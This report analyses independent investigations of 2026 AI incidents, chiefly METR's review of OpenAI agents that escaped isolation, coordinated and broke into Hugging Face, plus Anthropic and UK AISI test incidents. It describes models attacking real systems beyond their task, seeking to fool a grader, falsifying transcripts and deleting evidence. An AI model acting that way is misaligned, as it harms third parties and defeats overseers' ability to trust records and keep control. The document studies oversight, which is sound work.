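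### Two accounts of a test that reached real people

A public body may also be part of the event it investigates. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, was assessing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute reported that no harm resulted.

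Both organisations published an analysis in October 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how the Institute replayed the scenario to learn why the model had behaved this way. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. Not knowing that the target was real therefore does not seem to explain the model's behaviour.

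In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also noted that the test ran with internet access and with the safeguards against hacking turned off.

Anthropic had trained the model and the Institute had run the test, so each stood to gain if readers blamed the other's work. Their agreement that the model behaved badly is therefore more convincing than either account would be alone, because Anthropic was admitting something against its own interest.

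It is less help in judging the Institute's own decisions, including whether a model with its safeguards off should have been able to reach strangers on the internet and who should have been watching it. The Institute is poorly placed to judge these, however honest its staff are. Anthropic is not much better placed, because it supplied the model and depends on a good working relationship with the Institute. An investigator who had no part in the test would have been more convincing.

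The replays are also harder to interpret than an ordinary reconstruction, such as rerunning a car crash, because a model may recognise the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have better values, or they may have behaved well because they thought someone was watching.

### How the transport safety board works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an investigator that neither regulates the industry nor answers to the company. It examines every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It sets no safety rules and issues no fines for unsafe conduct, so when a regulator's weak oversight helped cause an accident, the board can criticise the regulator without judging its own work.

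The board's investigators can enter an accident site, take wreckage and records, test equipment and subpoena witnesses. But they cannot know every aircraft or train as well as its makers do, so the board invites companies, unions and agencies to take part as "parties". Parties must send people with relevant technical knowledge and may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives. They help gather and check the facts and can submit their own view of the cause, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the findings.

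Parties to an investigation must not release information from it without the board's approval. In 2018 Tesla publicly discussed the causes of a fatal crash in California while the board was still investigating, and the board removed it as a party. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. Either way, Tesla's departure could not stop the investigation, whereas a similar dispute could have ended a commissioned review.

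The board determines the "probable cause" of an accident but does not decide who is legally to blame, and its conclusions cannot be used in damages suits. Witnesses therefore have less to fear from speaking openly, though the underlying facts can still reach a court. The board can still be blunt about failures. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, it found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its weak supervision of drivers, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such testing.

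Nobody published a comparable study of Cruise. Quinn Emanuel left the company's safety processes to people with engineering expertise. Exponent had that expertise but wrote that Cruise's safety culture was beyond its scope. Each limit was reasonable on its own, but together they left a large gap that none of the public settlements filled.

The board ends most major investigations with recommendations. It keeps a public record of whether each one is open or closed and whether the response was acceptable. The Department of Transportation has to reply in writing within 90 days. The board cannot order anyone to comply, but its process is stricter than Meta's practice of grading its own progress, because the board judges the responses to its recommendations.

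The board has around 400 staff and costs taxpayers roughly $140 million a year. It usually publishes preliminary facts within weeks, but a full report often takes one to two years. Its Uber investigation took 20 months, while Quinn Emanuel's review took three. A company that changes its software every few weeks may no longer be using the system described in a report that arrives 20 months later.

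The party system also has a weakness. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), which the board commissioned, warned that the companies best able to help are often the ones victims will sue, so they have a reason to steer the investigation. The board still depends on their expertise, much as an AI investigator would depend on the developer to explain how it trained a model.

Even a good recommendation can take decades to carry out. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board began calling for technology that would automatically stop a train when its driver missed a signal. Congress required it on major lines in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people. The railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

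## What could outsiders establish about OpenAI's Hugging Face incident?

No public body in the United States investigates AI incidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents. So when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could decide whether to invite outside investigators, whom to pick and what to show them.

OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to message one another and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, partly with login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's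 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the pressure on OpenAI that week. At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, followed by a public technical report. It published that report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

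### What OpenAI let METR ask

METR published its proposal for investigating AI incidents on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, so readers can easily compare what METR wanted with what it accepted. Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

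The agreement listed seven questions for METR to answer. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

| Question in METR's proposal | METR's review | OpenAI's own account |
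|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Answered | Answered |
| How did the agents reason? | Answered, with quotations | Answered more briefly |
| Did they deceive anyone or collude? | Answered | Answered |
| Did the safeguards work? | Out of scope | Many were switched off or not running |
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Out of scope | Similar behaviour in training since May |
| Would the agents have done worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope | Tests of whether added safeguards reduced the behaviour |
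| How did training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope | Training had rewarded some cheating |
| Would the planned fixes work? | Out of scope | A plan, which OpenAI assessed itself |

The seventh question was reasonable. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. But OpenAI had added a question about the test while leaving its own training out of scope, so a reader could easily conclude that a badly designed test had caused the attack.

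OpenAI also set the review period, from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to an internal software service that the agents later misused. METR could not check this because anything earlier was out of scope. It saw only one transcript from before 7 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is not the period OpenAI set but is close to what METR could examine.

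The end date had better support. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. But agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The period therefore fits the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out much of what the agents did to OpenAI.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a high-level description of the review's scope and terms. Without that exception, OpenAI could have hidden the limits of the review as well as some of its findings. METR also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no important redactions that the text did not acknowledge.

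The redactions still left readers without some evidence. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. Removing them may protect a trade secret, but outsiders would need them to work out why the model behaved as it did.

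### How 285 transcripts became 1,300

During the first visit, which ended on 31 July, OpenAI gave the team about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the agents' messages. METR asked for more and received roughly 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day.

OpenAI had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This is a sensible way to find important evidence quickly, but METR could not tell how much the search had missed. In its first draft, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions.

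On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, but said it would continue without the data if the report made the gaps clear. OpenAI chose that option, saying that a complete set would take much longer to assemble. The review could easily have ended there, with a paragraph about its limitations.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, METR tested how large the gap was. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. In its transcripts, METR could find the agents behind only three of those 15 messages. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. OpenAI also repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and estimated that METR had seen roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

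OpenAI reported this figure to METR on 12 August and invited the team back. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to keep evidence from the investigators, since it had confirmed that its first selection was inadequate and then supplied a better one. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for ExploitGym agents whose records mentioned the main message board between 7 and 13 July. With the earlier set, this made about 1,300.

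After the second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. The extra transcripts gave it a nearly complete set, so it could see which agents wrote and read each message and follow their larger projects from day to day. It also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first planned, the public would probably not know about this.

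METR's best means of persuasion was a number showing how much it had not seen.

### What a sample of 100 messages can prove

METR repeated its check on the larger set. It drew 100 new messages at random from those written between 7 and 13 July, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the point where each one was written. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, they found which agent wrote the message but not the action, in some cases because the transcript stopped too early. They could not trace the last one.

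If agents outside the dataset had sent a large share of the messages, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included several of theirs. With 99 of the 100 traced to known agents, the standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that those agents wrote at least 95 percent of all the messages. METR's own estimate of "well over 95%" is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone can support.

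By the same calculation, between about 86 and 97 percent of messages had a recorded action. METR estimated a bit over 90 percent.

The first, much smaller sample had only 15 messages, which was too few to measure precisely how much of the attack the original 285 transcripts missed, but enough to show that the gap was very large. If the transcripts had covered 95 percent of the attack, the chance of tracing only six of the 15 messages would have been practically zero.

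Neither sample can rule out rare events. If 60 of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages described a successful attempt to wipe a log, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 9 percent of the time. The check measured how complete the evidence was, so METR had to search the whole set separately for unusual behaviour.

The sample also came only from the main message board, although agents used several other channels, including some on outside websites. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the messages sent through the same internal service. METR thought this estimate was consistent with what it had seen but did not check it carefully.

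### The model they couldn't run, and the one they had to use

METR had wanted investigators to be able to run the models themselves, but at OpenAI the team could not use the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

The UK AI Security Institute could replay its own incident with Claude Mythos 5, but METR could not run any such test on the main model at OpenAI. Transcripts show what the agents did in one set of circumstances and are a poor guide to what they would have done in others. OpenAI's decision to lock up a model that had just broken into another firm is understandable, but with a secure copy, the investigators could have changed one condition at a time, for example by giving the agents only solvable tasks or telling them explicitly to stay away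 from other companies' systems.

The other difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and three people could have read only a tiny part of them in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the attackers.

METR acknowledged that its analysis agents sometimes performed badly. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, and the investigators had to accept much of it without checking.

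They also worried that the analysis was too charitable. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent summarising the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the same behaviour, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

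METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Having the model summarise the evidence created a new kind of conflict of interest, because the model was itself under investigation and had just cooperated with other agents in activity that it recognised as out of bounds.

Analyzing the transcripts without AI was not realistic in the time available. A model from another developer would have been a less awkward choice, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided this, though it might have made more mistakes. Comparing two unrelated models' answers would at least have shown where the analysis depended on which model read the transcripts.

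### What the investigators found

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The total number of agents comes fairly directly from the records. The number of attackers is less certain because it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of what each agent was doing, but a moderate error would still leave hundreds of agents in the attack.

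The agents probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that such a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. Most people had initially assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but they didn't need to, because within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

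OpenAI's version of the test did not include the grader the agents were worried about. It never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

To test its account of the motive, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classed 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, with many interested in both. When it had to name one main motive, it chose the grader for about 60 percent and solutions or other attempts for about 30 percent. METR had no time to inspect these labels closely, so the percentages are rough, but the finding is still a good explanation of why most agents joined.

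Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part or objected to a particular tactic. METR also searched for agents that considered telling a human what was going on. It found between three and six, but none of them told a human.

The falsified records are the most important finding for anyone who relies on transcripts as evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people, because their written reasoning was about the grader. But human investigators would rely mainly on the same transcripts, and more thorough falsification would be harder to spot.

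Agents also tried to delete evidence from their transcripts. METR found no case in which they succeeded by 13 July. It could not rule out later success, because after that date the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems and METR was no longer allowed to look.

### What the public learned only from the outsiders

OpenAI and METR published on the same day, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work had informed its analysis. Some of what OpenAI reported may therefore have come from METR.

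OpenAI and METR differ most clearly over the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that agents had tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but OpenAI did not explain this. METR had no chance to ask, because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would think the tampering had always failed.

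OpenAI's and METR's accounts also differed on motive. OpenAI's technical report treated the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. A shorter post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also explained that many agents had kept attacking long after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the grader. In METR's account, the agents were trying to defeat the system that checks for cheating. That is more worrying than ordinary cheating, such as stealing an answer, because developers depend on such checks to find out whether their models behave well.

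METR also let readers see more of the agents' reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report contained almost none of the models' own words and none of its employees' reasoning. The complaint is fair, although OpenAI did quote some agents in the shorter post. Forlini noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt given to the agents. METR partly filled that gap by describing the instructions. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

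### What OpenAI disclosed about itself

OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about how it was run. In late May, six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

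A week later the agents had crashed the internal service by overloading it. OpenAI repaired it, accidentally wiped the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents built a new board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not understand that agents were communicating or why that mattered.

OpenAI also explained the training, which METR had not been allowed to examine. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward when it completes a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards by cheating. One was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it broke into where OpenAI kept the original and copied it. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs for the main model. Serious cases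 of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

This cause is plausible, and OpenAI admitted it against its own interest. But it has not been tested in the way METR proposed in July, by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The trends show that the misbehaviour grew during training, but not which part of the training caused it.

OpenAI's claims about its safeguards warrant more caution. OpenAI wrote in the shorter post that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No such monitor was running during these tests. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this behaviour. If those improvements are part of the current system, its success on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch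 a different one.

METR did not check any of this. OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Elsewhere in the report, it describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to assist its outside lawyers. That arrangement may help keep CrowdStrike's work legally privileged, as it can after data breaches. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for what CrowdStrike confirmed, though this does not prove that OpenAI is hiding anything.

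Facebook likewise admitted more about Myanmar than BSR had found. A company can admit more than its reviewer finds when the reviewer has agreed not to examine the company's own decisions. But the company then chooses what to admit, and outsiders cannot tell what it left out.

### Was it independent?

METR wrote that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents. Critics replied that the exercise should not have been called independent, because OpenAI chose the dates and questions, controlled the evidence, could redact the text, and could decide not to invite METR next time. In their view, OpenAI got the credit for an independent investigation without accepting the scrutiny that normally comes with one.

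The critics are right about the terms, but METR was more independent in some ways than others. It took no fee, wrote its own conclusions, and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. However, it depended on OpenAI to set the scope and supply nearly all the evidence. The checks with random messages made METR less dependent on OpenAI for evidence, because they let it show how much of the activity on the board it had seen, whatever OpenAI intended, but no similar check could help with the scope.

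Some critics thought METR should have withdrawn once it saw how much had happened outside the permitted dates. Withdrawing would have put pressure on OpenAI, which had already announced the collaboration, but it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account, including its statement about the logs. METR's decision to stay looks right, though it might have asked more firmly for the earlier transcripts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a model trained while others were already using message boards, and the investigators could see almost none of that history.

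The review sets a good precedent for access to evidence. OpenAI let METR's team return twice, handed over raw reasoning, arranged conversations with nine researchers in the middle of a crisis, and allowed METR to describe the review's limits. But the agreed scope excluded the causes of the incident and the company's response to it, so another company that copied the whole agreement would exclude them too. A company that copied only the original plan for a two-day visit would get a much worse report than the one METR eventually published.

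### What is still open

In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. It admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That wider review would have to explain who saw the warnings in May and June, what they told their managers, and who decided to let the tests continue.

These questions are about people. METR's strength is analysing how models behave, so it would not have been the obvious choice to answer them even with a broader scope. A reviewer would need access to emails and staff, as Quinn Emanuel had at Cruise, and enough technical knowledge to judge whether the warnings were clear at the time.

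California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court may therefore be the first outsider to establish whether the safeguards were inadequate and the attack foreseeable. METR's report is of limited help with either question, because its scope excluded safeguards and nearly everything that happened before July. But the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce internal messages and to let the state's lawyers question employees under oath.

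OpenAI's own report may be more useful to the state. The observations in late May and the advice on 27 June suggest that some employees had seen the danger, even if senior people had not. OpenAI can answer that the agents used previously unknown security flaws, and that seeing agents pass notes is very different from foreseeing an attack on another company.

California's lawsuit could also lead other AI companies to omit missed warnings from their incident reports, much as lawyers keep findings about data breaches out of writing. If the state settles, it could reduce that risk by giving OpenAI credit for its disclosures, as federal prosecutors did with Cruise.

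## What terms have AI companies offered outside reviewers since?

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. By the next day it had found three break-ins. It missed a fourth, which emerged in August while staff were gathering transcripts for METR.

### The three incidents Anthropic found first

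Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. In each test, built by an outside firm called Irregular, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret string. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

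In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four runs, and each time it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

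In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public might never have heard about the intrusions if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted Anthropic to look.

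### How the fourth incident came to light

Anthropic was already talking to METR about an outside review when it announced the three incidents on 30 July. It had used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, staff assembling material for METR found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic disclosed on 9 September that one of them, from January, recorded an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into real systems.

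METR did not find this incident, but Anthropic might have found it later, or not at all, if it had not had to prepare evidence for an outside reviewer. In July, staff searched hurriedly for serious cases. To supply the reviewer, they had to work out which transcripts existed, which is a better way to notice that some are missing. This is one case based on Anthropic's own account, though a company has little reason to invent a story about overlooking a break-in.

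METR's random sample of messages had just shown that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the attack. At both companies, the first internal search was much less complete than the people running it had thought.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

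This is reassuring, but less so than the huge number makes it seem. Four incidents make a small test, and a search that catches only two-thirds of such incidents would still find all four about a fifth of the time. Claude was also judging Claude. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The wider search did catch the incident, so it did not fail in quite the same way, but an outsider could usefully check a sample of what it did not flag.

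### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It meant that people had set up the tests badly, and that the models had reasonably believed everything they attacked was part of the exercise. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had shown two faults of their own: they had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been recklessly willing to cause harm to finish a task.

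Anthropic reached the new explanation mainly by reading the models' actions and reasoning more closely, and it ran experiments as a further check. Researchers edited what Mythos 5 could see and restarted it from points partway through its transcript. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

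They also reran the research model. Its stopping had been the most encouraging part of the July report, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck. The September account also mentions that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which Anthropic had left out in July.

Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly. The correction can't be credited to METR, since METR had reported nothing by then, and extra time and better methods are enough to explain it. Knowing that METR would soon read the same transcripts may still have made Anthropic less willing to defend a weak argument.

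Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, particularly compared with Microsoft, which took six months to correct its account of the Exchange Online hack. The correction is also a good reason to treat any company's first explanation as provisional. Anyone who read only the July report would have concluded that the main remedy was to configure the tests properly.

### METR's investigation of the four incidents

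Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it was "planning" a review by METR. By 9 September, Anthropic and METR had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents.

The terms Anthropic described are better than the ones METR had accepted at OpenAI a few weeks earlier. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, whereas OpenAI had limited it to fixed dates. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. In July, Anthropic had also talked about letting METR run the models involved, which METR could not do with the main model at OpenAI. That access would allow METR to repeat and vary the experiments behind the new explanation.

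Anthropic's summary of the agreement doesn't mention access to Irregular, though Irregular built all four tests and the open internet connection resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular is conducting its own investigation. If METR studies only the models, no independent reviewer will have examined why neither company noticed for months that supposedly sealed tests were online.

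If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published a report by early December. An extension would explain the delay, and a thorough investigation may well need one. The agreement's terms are good, but the public will have no findings until the report appears.

The agreement does not cover the separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. METR would be an awkward choice to review that incident because the Institute is one of METR's funders, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report.

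### What "employee-like" access means

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. Anthropic and other developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

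Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, desks in the office, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment team. It encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on risk. It does not pay METR for the work. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

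Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, details of its model design, and material covered by attorney-client privilege. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These details come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site.

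If Anthropic had a law firm investigate a serious failure, as companies often do after data breaches, the most important documents could fall into the category for privileged material, even though that category seemed harmless when the two sides agreed to it.

Still, this arrangement solves a problem METR had at OpenAI, where it had to negotiate its questions and dates during a crisis. METR's remit at Anthropic covers incidents as well as general risks, and a team that is already on site and knows the systems could start work on the next failure immediately.

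Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners have more power than METR, because a bank cannot remove them and their employer can punish the bank. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, and it has turned down other evaluators. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

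Critics quoted by IT之家 saw a conflict of interest, pointed to the auditing industry's record, and wanted stronger government regulation. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be seen working with METR. It was preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, and the material it showed investors that week discussed safety at length.

### Older terms for METR's other work at Anthropic

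METR has since published some work about Anthropic that the October terms don't cover. The older terms varied among two reviews of the company's August risk report and a larger study of its research.

In the first review of the risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and explained that Anthropic had engaged them before the October announcement, without the access that the announcement describes. They worked under the older veto and redaction right and expected different terms in future.

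The second review, published on 5 November, concerned Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and internal versions of that estimate. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Internally, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

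Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was not false, but a reader would have pictured something well short of double. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out. It is a good example of what an outside reader can do with even limited access to an internal document.

METR had also reviewed the February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned to change the section before METR's review came out, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original. This is good practice for reviewers in general, because readers who see only a verdict on the corrected text don't learn what needed correcting.

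The larger study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

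Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, not just information in the narrow categories it had announced three weeks before publication. This may be because the study began two months before that announcement. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether the true figure is closer to 1.3 or 3.

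Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's UK office, refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted information in a reply dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White argued that the information could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

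Casar (2026), a US congressman who had asked Anthropic about the test incidents, complained on 2 September that the company had not released the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions. One was how often models used inside the company had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, which partly meets his requests. But a reviewer invited by Anthropic can see much more than the elected representatives who wrote to the company, and those representatives have to rely on the reviewer.

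### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, none of which is investigating a particular incident.

Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. The central question, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them safe. Apollo will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during use by OpenAI's own staff, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice.

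METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can set its own priorities within that run and test checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training. This is a real improvement on August, when OpenAI had kept training outside METR's scope. But the agreement covers only one run, and OpenAI has not promised that it is the one that produced the Hugging Face attackers. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

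Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but a firm that OpenAI has reportedly tried to buy, and that works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, is not an obvious choice to assess OpenAI.

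Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce warned in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The table compares these agreements with the ones at Anthropic. Only the first row describes an investigation of specific incidents, although METR's standing access to Anthropic could also lead to one. Dashes mark terms missing from the accounts above.

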